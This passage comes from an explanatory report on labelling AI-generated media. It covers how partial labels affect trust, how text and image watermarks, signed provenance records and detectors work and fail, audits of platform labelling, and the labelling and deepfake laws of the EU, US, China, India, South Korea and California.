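The two coverage rates are close to the ones Rijsbosch and colleagues measured for test uploads and for deepfakes. Halving the coverage makes an unlabelled post noticeably less trustworthy. Wrongly labelling more genuine posts hardly affects the unlabelled ones but makes the labels much less reliable. Labels are also much less reliable in a feed with few synthetic posts, as the last row shows.

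These figures don't separate deliberate deceptions from other synthetic posts, but people who mean to deceive avoid labels. Suppose that 60 of the 300 synthetic posts are deliberate deceptions, and that only 6 of them are labelled, compared with 174 of the other 240. Overall coverage is still 60%. Deliberate deceptions make up 6% of the whole feed but 6.7% of the unlabelled posts (54 of 806). In this example, a missing label halves the chance that a post is synthetic but slightly raises the chance that someone is trying to deceive the viewer, because most of the labelled posts are honest.

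Some evidence from an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues fits this pattern. Platforms generally labelled a larger share of the deepfakes found with keywords such as "madewithai" than of those found with words such as "war" and "flood". One possible reason they give is that creators who advertise their use of AI are less likely to remove the marks. The samples were small, and a creator who leaves out a hashtag may have forgotten it.

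To interpret a missing label correctly, a viewer would need to know roughly how common synthetic posts are and what share of them platforms label. An average for the whole platform would not be enough, because the share may be high for cartoonish clips and low for fake war footage. Platforms publish little of this information. The EU has a public database of moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not use it to work out how much synthetic media platforms identify or label. A platform cannot count the fakes it misses, so it would have to estimate the number by having experts check a random sample of posts.

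It isn't clear that publishing the figures would change how people read labels. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, cite earlier research in which the implied truth effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which participants imagine a platform with automatic labels, some are told that the system makes both kinds of mistake, and all then judge the same four posts.

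Another approach is to label genuine content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that adding "Verified" labels offset the implied truth effect in research by Pennycook's team, and suggest that a "Human-made" label might do the same for pictures. But a "Human-made" label could strengthen the mistake Höltervennhoff and colleagues found, since a human-made picture can still illustrate a false claim.

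### Viewers misled by the labelling system

Suppose a platform wrongly labels the bystander's footage of police charging a crowd in Lyon "AI-generated". The platform has then led viewers to believe, falsely, that no camera filmed the charge. It did not intend to deceive them, so it is not in Doug's position, but Shiffrin's duty to take due care not to pass on inaccurate information still applies to it. Viewers can seldom spot the mistake themselves. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded brain activity in 30 people and found equivalent responses to real and AI-generated faces, which suggests that viewers can find little in a picture to show that its label is wrong.

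The platform should let the bystander appeal, correct the label promptly, and tell people who saw the wrong one. Correcting only the post would leave most of those people misinformed, since few viewers go back to an old clip. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its own detection system has added, but not those based on more reliable signals. This helps people with genuine footage, but it also helps Doug. EU rules give platforms no guidance on handling mislabelling.

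A vaguer label would be wrong less often but would also tell viewers less. Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI Info" after users complained that their pictures had been wrongly labelled, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues question how much the new wording still tells viewers. One of their focus groups worried that mislabelled historical photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust. A participant's reaction to this became the title of the 2026 version of their paper, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

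A platform that announces that it labels AI content should tell viewers how much it misses. When a viewer believes an unlabelled fake, the person who posted it deceived her, and the platform said nothing about that clip. But she is relying on a labelling system that the platform set up. A bakery that puts "contains nuts" stickers on some of its cakes has the same duty. A customer with an allergy will reasonably assume that the other cakes are safe, so if the bakery knows that its stickers reach only 60% of the cakes with nuts, it has to tell her.

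A viewer who doubts a true post because of an accurate label has the weakest complaint, since nobody has told her anything false. But if a platform knows that readers take "AI-generated" to mean "unsupervised", it can prevent some mistakes by describing what AI did.

Whether partial labelling is better than none depends on how viewers treat unlabelled posts. Suppose that, in the earlier feed of 1,000 posts, an unaided viewer correctly judges 60% of the synthetic posts and 60% of the genuine ones, roughly as in the detection experiments.

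| How the viewer decides | Coverage | Synthetic posts believed | Genuine posts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own judgement, with no labels | none | 120 | 280 |
| Labels alone | 60% | 120 | 14 |
| Labels alone | 30% | 210 | 14 |
| Labels, then her own judgement of the rest | 60% | 48 | 288 |
| Labels, then her own judgement of the rest | 30% | 84 | 288 |

Labels help a viewer catch fakes if she keeps judging the unlabelled posts. If she stops judging them and only 30% of fakes are labelled, she believes more fakes than she would without labels, although she rejects far fewer genuine posts. But someone who would otherwise believe everything in her feed believes fewer fakes with labels, whatever share of fakes is labelled.

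The German experiment suggests that people still use their own judgement, since unlabelled pictures gained so little. Partial labelling therefore probably leaves most viewers better informed about where pictures come from. It helps the targets of deliberate deception least, because the posts meant to deceive them are seldom labelled. They could be worse off if a platform lets them think it labels nearly all synthetic media.

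## What watermarks, signed records and detectors can establish

Because a platform doesn't see how a user's clip was made, it bases its label on the poster's word, a mark the generator left in the file, or software that estimates the clip's origin from its appearance. Each kind of evidence supports a narrower conclusion than most viewers would draw from the label.

### A watermark in the choice of words

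A written passage offers few places to hide a signal, because anyone who copies the words leaves everything else behind. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put the signal in the choice of words. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and often several candidates would do. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the preceding text to split the vocabulary in a way that looks random, then slightly raises the odds of the words in one part, the "green" set. The split changes at every step, so readers see no favourite vocabulary. Someone who knows the secret rule for splitting can rebuild the green sets, count the green words and compare the count with chance:

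z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of words in the text, *γ* is the share of the vocabulary in the green set, and *g* is the number of green words. Unmarked text should contain about *γT* green words by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so *z* measures how many standard deviations *g* is above the count expected by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 green words has a *z* of about 4.2, and only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. The same proportion is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. With 26 green words out of 40, *z* is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 35 would score that high.

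*A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses a threshold of 4 as an example, for which the formula gives about 3 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. A passage could reach that threshold with as few as 16 words if all were green. The method also needs passages in which the model has a real choice of words, and it has almost none after "The quick brown fox".

*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports tests in which false alarms were consistently more common than the formula predicts, because *z* only approximates how green words are distributed. Repeated phrases can make this worse, since a word that is green by chance counts again each time the phrase is repeated.

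Products now use relatives of this method. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text runs a kind of tournament between candidate words, in which a secret key and the preceding words influence the winner. Anthropic uses a version of it in the Claude models it has launched since 2 August 2026. Anthropic cautions, CMOtech UK reports, that the watermark indicates only how likely it is that Claude was involved. If the check finds no watermark, a person or another company's model may have written the text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the mark may also appear when someone used Claude only to proofread, format or translate their own words. If a mourner used Claude to translate a eulogy they had written, a positive result would correctly indicate that Claude was involved but mislead readers about who wrote it.

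Outsiders without the key struggle to tell whether a company watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude models thousands of times to write out a long number and then pick one of four fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding words, each number should bias the choice of fruit in its own consistent direction. Ten early versions of the test found no such bias in Claude Fable, which Anthropic says it watermarks. A redesigned version found a clear bias in Claude Fable but none in two Claude models that Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time.

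Desyatirikov called this apparent success inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, rejecting some numbers more often than others, and an open model with no watermark had shown a tilt of about the same size in a similar test. In November, after Anthropic had listed the other two models as marked, one of them developed a matching tilt, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. For now, readers depend on Anthropic's own detector. Access to it is limited, though the company plans to widen it, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

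### Watermarks in pictures, sound and video

A picture has much more room for a signal than a paragraph does. One program, the encoder, changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, in which the encoder works on the finished picture, so Google can use it with any generator. Other systems add the pattern while the model generates the picture. Google's SynthID also marks the pixels of video and the frequencies of audio.

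Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao all use SynthID, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as a partner that will join them soon. Meta and Amazon had also deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025, according to *AI Watermarking*. By May 2026, Google counted more than 100 billion images and videos with its watermark.

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, explains the detector's two possible results. "Watermark detected" means that a participating company's tool probably generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the detector found no confident signal, but the file could still come from a company outside the scheme, or heavy editing could have weakened the mark. OpenAI's separate checker for images and audio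 recognises only output from OpenAI's own tools.

Google's own tests suggest the image mark is robust. In a 2025 evaluation of one version, the detector recognised 99.72% of marked images even under the worst alterations tested, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The next-best method recognised 83.37%. Still, marks of every kind can be lost by accident, and a determined person may be able to remove or forge them.

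### What a signature proves

A signed provenance record works differently, because it contains a statement that people can read. Content Credentials follow a technical standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. The process has five steps:

1. A camera or editing program runs the file through a mathematical function that produces a short code, the file's fingerprint. Changing a single pixel would produce a different code.
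2. The program adds a statement of where the file came from and what has happened to it, such as "taken with this camera, then cropped".
3. It signs the fingerprint and the statement with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an organisation that the viewer's software trusts confirms who the key belongs to.
5. The viewer's software calculates the fingerprint again, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and the certificate.

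If a signed record passes verification, the viewer learns who signed it and that neither the file nor the statement has changed since. She has to trust the signer for the rest. Jia and colleagues note that an authentic signed history can leave out an event that matters.

Even an accurate and complete record does not show that the filmed scene is real. Suppose the teenager behind the coup video had hired actors and filmed them with a camera that signs its recordings. Every entry in the record would be valid and correct, even though no coup had happened. According to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, people who click on LinkedIn's Content Credentials symbol see whether someone used generative AI, which software or camera made the file, the date, and who issued the credentials. All of these details could be accurate even if the caption were false.

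A signed record holds much more information than a watermark but is easier to lose, so a company can store the full record elsewhere and use a watermark to point to it.

### Marking fakes or authenticating real footage

Most of these systems mark synthetic items, but a camera that signs its recordings authenticates genuine ones. The difference matters most when someone is determined to deceive viewers, because that person has every reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark, while a photographer with real footage benefits from keeping the signed record.

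Suppose a viewer thinks a dramatic clip is equally likely to be genuine or a deliberate fake. Suppose also that 5% of deliberate fakes carry a mark that software can read and 0.1% carry a false record of genuine origin (both figures are invented).

| What the viewer's software finds | Chance that the clip is genuine |
|---|---|
| No synthetic mark | 51% |
| A signed camera record, if 10% of genuine clips have one | 99% |
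| No camera record, if 10% of genuine clips have one | 47% |
| No camera record, if 90% of genuine clips have one | 9% |

She can infer almost nothing from the missing synthetic mark, while a camera record is nearly conclusive evidence that a camera was there. Authentication therefore serves her better against a determined deceiver, at least for clips that have a record. The last row shows its weakness. Once most genuine footage has a record, viewers can reasonably doubt footage without one, including a real clip from a bystander with an old phone.

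Marking synthetic media is more useful against ordinary confusion than against deliberate deception. Many people post generated clips without meaning to fool anyone, and others copy those clips without the explanatory caption. A watermark can stay in the copy without any effort from the copier, so the next platform can still identify the clip as synthetic.

### Detectors that judge by appearance

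When a file has neither a mark nor a record, software can look for statistical traces of generation, but its accuracy depends heavily on its training data. In a comparison by Jia and colleagues, a detector called SAFE was right 88.4% of the time on images from unfamiliar generators but only 58.6% on unfamiliar kinds of images. When researchers applied image detectors to video without retraining them, the detectors averaged between 35% and 54% across four generators, no better than guessing.

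Tests of commercial products show a similar spread. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave five detectors 15 authentic photographs from the Iran war. ScamAI wrongly called six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT three, and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the best products, because a detector that wrongly flags nearly one genuine photograph in five could still get all 15 right by luck. But the worst result is alarming, because anyone who wants to dismiss a real photograph could cite a detector's mistake as evidence.

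The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that detectors did better on real images than on fake ones. They had particular trouble with real photographs altered with AI. The White House had posted one, of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most detectors classified it as real. Such pictures are probably the hardest for viewers too, since nearly everything in them is real.

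Text detectors have improved, and one called Pangram tends to score very well in independent tests. The Reuters Institute notes that such tools remain vulnerable to new models and to natural changes in how people write.

A detector's flags, like labels, are less reliable where fakes are rare. Jia and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Among 10,000 items of which 100 are synthetic, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99, so only about 48% of the flagged items would be synthetic. That is good enough for choosing what a human should examine first, but much too weak to support a public accusation.

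### From the generator to the viewer

A mark helps a viewer only if every step between the generator and her works. Suppose, with invented rates, that tools mark 80% of synthetic items and that 60% of those marks survive. Platforms read the mark and show a label for half of the remaining items, and viewers notice half of those labels:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

Viewers notice a disclosure on only 12% of synthetic items. Marking every item would raise this to 15%, while labelling every item whose mark survives would raise it to 24%. If only 10% of deliberate deceivers' items started with a mark, viewers would notice a disclosure on 1.5% of them.

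Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) and judged that 38% had adequate watermarking and 8% had adequate labelling of deepfakes. Marking seems to have improved since, at least among the best-known tools. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of the 17.

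Platforms have been slower to act on the signals. Nine of the 40 platforms in the policy study by Gao and colleagues said they use such signals to find AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, tested five platforms in autumn 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos. The platforms labelled 169, or about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

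Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second round of testing in March 2026, with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table shows these results alongside those of the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
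| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |

Instagram's rise is probably too steep for better labelling alone to explain. The two audits used different tools, and the September figures come from only 17 uploads per platform, or eight for YouTube. All the testers uploaded their files with the marks intact, as honest users would, so the rates overstate how often platforms label deliberate fakes.

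Some failures come from poor coordination. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for news media, explains that Meta AI records the use of AI in a metadata field. Instagram recognised some images marked this way, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms also sometimes use C2PA data internally without displaying it, Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator.

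Platforms commonly strip marks from uploads, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers look for had mostly survived when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signal to the downloaded file, so that its label could follow the clip elsewhere.

A label can also be placed where few people will see it. Of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, 60% on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. On TikTok and X, every label was directly visible.

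Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* presents an August 2026 test conducted jointly with WITNESS. Of 13 companies with generators, seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised all the images from its own company's tool.

### Mistakes at scale

Even with a false alarm rate of one in a million, a platform that checks a billion genuine items would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. At 0.1%, the rate in Google's evaluation, it would wrongly flag a million.

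Companies can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, which makes watermarks in long texts only slightly harder to detect. In the earlier example of 200 words, a false alarm rate of one in a million requires 134 green words, four more than the text had. A 40-word text would need 36, or 90% of its words, and few marked texts would reach that. A strict threshold therefore protects human writers but misses most short marked posts, and short posts make up much of social media.

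The arithmetic also assumes that errors are random. If a type of image or a style of writing resembles the mark, the same people could be wrongly accused repeatedly, even with a very low average false-positive rate.

A label can also mislead when the detector is right, as Meta's "Made with AI" label did by exaggerating AI's role in minor edits. Measuring how much AI someone used would not solve the problem, because a single generated obscenity can change the meaning of a speech, as Leibowicz (2024) points out in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*.

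### Records that identify people

Provenance records can reveal more about a creator than viewers need to know. A viewer who wants to know whether a camera recorded a scene seldom needs anyone's name, but a record can include the date, the device and an identifier that leads back to an account. Jia and colleagues accept that persistent identifiers help people investigate abuse, but warn that they can expose confidential work and vulnerable users. They recommend that records reveal no more than the claim requires, and that whoever holds the information keep it only as long as they have a reason to. An account name is also weak proof of who did something, because people share accounts and thieves take them over.

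Checking a file can also put privacy at risk. Google's public detector deletes uploads after giving a result but keeps a digital signature of each one for 24 hours. The risk is modest for most people, but a journalist with leaked footage might hesitate to upload it.

Privacy and disclosure hardly conflict for synthetic items, because a label such as "Generated with a Google tool" gives the viewer what she needs without revealing who typed the request. They do conflict for genuine footage. If a bystander films police charging a crowd in Lyon, a signed record tying her clip to a particular phone at a particular time makes it easier to believe, but the police may want the same information.

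A camera maker could sign on behalf of all its devices, so the record would show that one of its cameras took the clip, but not whose. Viewers would still not know whether to trust the person who chose what to film and what to cut. A newsroom could address this by checking the full record in private, removing the identifying details and signing the public copy in its own name. The bystander would have to trust the newsroom to keep her identity secret, and viewers would have to trust that it had checked the record.

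## Which laws protect audiences and which protect depicted people

In most countries, Ethel could sue Doug over his fake video of her. The voters he deceived usually could not, because older laws mostly treat a fake as an injury to the person it shows or to a business. Newer rules on marking AI output and labelling fakes protect audiences more directly, but they leave enforcement to public authorities.

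### Laws for depicted people

Defamation law lets a person sue over a false statement that damages her reputation. Ethel would have to show that viewers took the video as a factual claim about her. Because she is a politician, U.S. law would also require her to prove that Doug knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which should be easy since he made it up. A prominent label would probably defeat her case, because viewers who know a scene is invented don't take it as fact. Any damages would go to her, even though her claim depends on what viewers believe.

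Publicity rights, which many American states recognise, give people control over commercial uses of their name, face or voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extends this protection to AI voice imitations. Consent matters more than deception under these laws, so a label does not usually protect the advertiser. EU data protection law also gives living people a claim over their image. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that a business needs a legal basis to use an identifiable person's data in a deepfake.

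Laws on intimate deepfakes come closest to addressing the wrong that Kirkpatrick and Benn describe. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or fake, of identifiable people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. But the Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image, a condition absent from Benn's argument.

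According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act also bans the use of AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content showing identifiable people. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Laws that depend on confusion but exclude the confused

Some laws depend on whether an audience was likely to be misled, but give the right to sue to someone other than the audience. Under the Lanham Act, the main American trademark statute, a celebrity can sue over a fake advertisement if consumers are likely to think she endorsed the product, and a competitor can sue over false advertising. But the Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a consumer tricked into buying a disappointing product cannot sue under the Act.

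English law has a similar rule against passing off. In 2015 the singer Rihanna won a case against the clothes shop Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her picture on it, because shoppers were likely to think she had approved it. Although the shoppers were the ones likely to be misled, the legal claim belonged to Rihanna.

Laws that protect depicted people help viewers when the celebrity wants to stop the advertisement. They don't help when the person depicted has agreed to it, as the actor who licensed his face to the skincare company did. Nobody could use them over the reporters in the coup video, because those reporters were invented.

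### Fraud and consumer protection

Fraud law lets a deceived person sue, but she usually has to prove that someone knowingly told her something false, meant her to rely on it, and caused her a loss when she did. A company whose employee sends money after hearing a cloned voice of the director can prove this. A viewer of the coup video lost only a few minutes, so a fraud claim would fail, even though she was wronged on Korsgaard's account.

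Under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, without proving that the business intended to deceive them. Only the Commission can enforce this federal rule, but many states let consumers bring their own cases, generally after a loss.

EU law prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, including by leaving out important information, and requires member states to offer harmed consumers remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* warns that a missing AI disclosure could count as a misleading omission, particularly in advertising and influencer marketing. Someone who bought the skincare company's cream because she thought the skin on screen was real might therefore have a claim, but Doug's voters would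 not, because he was not selling them anything.

After calls imitated Joe Biden, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. People who receive calls with such voices without having agreed to them can claim $500 for each one, whether or not the voice fooled them. Deceived listeners therefore have a remedy, but under a law meant to protect them from unwanted calls.

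| Law | What it depends on | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false claim that damages a reputation | The depicted person |
| False endorsement | Consumers' likely confusion | The person who seems to endorse the product |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | An intimate image published without consent | The depicted person, for removal; public authorities |
| Fraud | A knowing falsehood and a resulting loss | The deceived person |
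| EU consumer law | A business practice that misleads | Harmed consumers; public authorities |
| Article 50 of the AI Act | A missing mark or disclosure | Public authorities; anyone may complain |

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and mainly protects audiences. Its aims include reducing deception and fraud and helping people make informed decisions. A depicted person's consent does not remove the duty to disclose. The Commission's guidelines give its interpretation of the article, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

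Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers must also give people who may encounter the content a way to check it, but need not record its full history.

A system does not have to mark its output if it only does standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. The guidelines list spell-checking, translation, noise reduction and the removal of dust spots as examples. A summary of an article, a replaced face or an inserted object needs a mark. The flood picture whose photographer used AI to remove dust therefore needs no mark.

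**Disclosure of deepfakes.** Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must tell people that a deepfake is artificial by the time they first see or hear it. Neither the provider's hidden mark nor a notice buried in menus or terms of use is enough. If people are likely to join a video partway through, the deployer should repeat the disclosure where possible.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the coup video's reporters and the damaged Lancaster bridge would qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. A strict reading would exclude the reporters. The Commission also judges authenticity by how something was made, not by whether its content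 is true. An accurate but unlabelled reconstruction of a protest can therefore be a deepfake, which fits the argument that its viewers are deceived about their evidence.

The test is whether the item could mislead part of the foreseeable audience, including children and people who know little about AI, regardless of whether the deployer intends to deceive anyone. *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026), an industry letter about the draft guidelines, objected that this judged content by its most easily misled viewer and would cause "systemic over-labelling". The final guidelines still reject the average viewer as the test, but they do not require deployers to anticipate every later copy. This seems fair, since a deployer who knows that children will see a clip can reasonably be expected to allow for them.

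**Personal use.** People who act in a purely personal capacity are exempt, even when they post deepfakes on social media. Doug would be exempt if he acted alone, but a campaign that employed him would not. The teenager behind the coup video is a harder case. Living in Burkina Faso would not exempt him if he posted it today, because the rules cover deployers abroad who foresee viewers in the EU. The Commission counts an activity as professional if it regularly earns money, so his exemption would depend on whether his account did. The seven euros he earned from one video are weak evidence of that.

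A platform that only carries other people's deepfakes is not a deployer under the EU AI Act. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels but cannot use Article 50 to make them do so. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent marking of deceptive media among the possible measures. It applies whatever technology produced the media, so it can cover a picture doctored in Photoshop, which Article 50 cannot. However, it does not guarantee viewers a label on any particular post.

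**Art and satire.** Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it may take a form that does not spoil them. This exception does not cover works that both inform and entertain, or satire that the audience might not recognise. The video in which Jordan Peele voices Barack Obama would probably count as satire, but disclosing this only partway through would be risky, because viewers must be told in time even when a work is satirical.

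Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must at least include fact-checking, and any substantive AI change after it ends the exemption. A newspaper's AI-written summary of a council decision needs no label if an editor has reviewed it this way and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility.

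This rule helps readers by bringing labels closer to what they take them to mean. In the headline experiments by Altay and Gilardi, people seemed to take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody had supervised the machine. If publishers use the exemption, the public-interest text that carries a label will often be unsupervised. Deepfakes have no equivalent exemption, so a newspaper must label one even if an editor has approved it.

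### The code, its signatories and the penalties

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking rule. The extra time did not apply to the rule on disclosing deepfakes. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code asks providers to use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata, because it considers no single technique sufficient. Deployers can use an EU icon, which comes in three variants, or an equivalent label. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories promise to place labels where people will notice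 them under normal conditions.

The code had 266 signatories by 18 November, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). Of these, 219 had signed the section on labelling and 103 the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok, were not on the list. They still have to obey the law, but must show that they comply in other ways and can expect more questions from regulators.

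Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two.

### What a deceived viewer can do

Anyone who has grounds to believe that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority that supervises it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants need no specific interest in the case, so a viewer does not have to prove that a fake harmed or even fooled her. In principle, this suits audiences better than fraud or defamation law.

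But a complaint does not bring her compensation. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, only requires authorities to consider complaints in their supervision and handle them under their own procedures. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's preamble, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights AI systems affect. That is broadly true for Ethel, who can use defamation and data protection law, but much less true for her voters, who have neither bought anything nor lost money.

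The AI Act extended an EU directive that lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups, so an organisation could ask a court to order a business to label its deepfakes. Some national courts may also treat Article 50 as a duty owed to individual viewers, as German law does with certain protective statutes. Even then, a viewer who wanted damages would have to show a loss.

### Rules in China, India, South Korea and California

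China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms far more responsibility than the EU's do. Providers must put hidden labels in a file's metadata and visible or audible ones on content that could confuse the public, including text. Platforms must check the metadata and label the post accordingly. If the metadata has no label but the user says AI was involved, the platform labels the post as possibly synthetic. If the platform finds only traces of AI generation, it labels the post as suspected synthetic. These gradations convey uncertainty more accurately than a plain "AI-generated" label.

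The measures' stated purpose is to protect citizens' rights and the public interest, so they serve audiences, but through administrative supervision rather than rights that viewers could enforce. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis" separately protect depicted people by requiring a person's consent before anyone edits their face or voice.

India protects both audiences and depicted people in one set of rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026. The rules cover realistic synthetic audio and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Platforms must ensure that this material is prominently labelled, and large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic and check the answer. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover a tenth of the picture, but the final rules do not. The labels are for viewers, while depicted people have the quickest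 remedy, the removal of intimate or impersonating images within two hours of a complaint.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to businesses that offer AI products. They must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, label its output, and give clear notice when a result is hard to distinguish from reality, with a lighter rule for art. An ordinary person who posts the result has no such duty. The law therefore protects the customer of an AI service more than a stranger who later sees the clip. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, which can reach 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Korean election law protects voters more strictly by banning realistic campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled.

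California's AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, and does not cover text. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer a free detection tool, and let users add a visible label, which a user who wants to deceive people can decline. From January 2027, large platforms must show users available provenance information, which should close part of that gap. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, but only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can sue. Like the EU's complaint system, the Act is meant to protect viewers but does not let them enforce it.

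### Listeners, speakers and the First Amendment

In the United States, a law that protects audiences may violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours and refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected, though fraud remains punishable. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) concludes that, in most cases, governments can regulate only deepfakes that fall into a traditionally unprotected category of speech. The coup video would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

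Supporters of disclosure rules reply that free speech serves listeners too. *The Right to Reality* (Frazier, 2023) proposes a right that belongs to the audience. Platforms would sort content into four classes by the risk that AI had made or altered it, from negligible to high, and users could eventually filter by class. Frazier argues that such a rule is easier to defend than a ban because it removes nothing and favours no viewpoint. He expects difficulties in federal law, so he looks to state constitutions, some of which protect speech more broadly.

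The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed disclosure rules because they inform the audience. In *Zauderer* (1985) it let states require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information, partly because the value of advertising lies in what it tells consumers. In *Citizens United* (2010) it upheld disclaimers on election advertisements because they inform voters.

Opponents answer that a compulsory label forces people to say something they don't want to say. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to extend *Zauderer* to notices that California required of pregnancy centres. Frazier's classes face a further difficulty because, while "AI made this" may be a plain fact, "there is a moderate risk that AI made this" is an estimate, and platforms' estimates are often wrong. Requiring a newspaper to publish such an estimate beside its own article looks much less like a neutral disclosure.

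Courts have so far been sceptical of laws on election deepfakes. In 2024 California prohibited materially deceptive election content around elections. Unusually, the law let anyone who received the content sue, as well as the candidate. It allowed satire only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of it, noting that the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down. He also rejected a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such content, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what users post.

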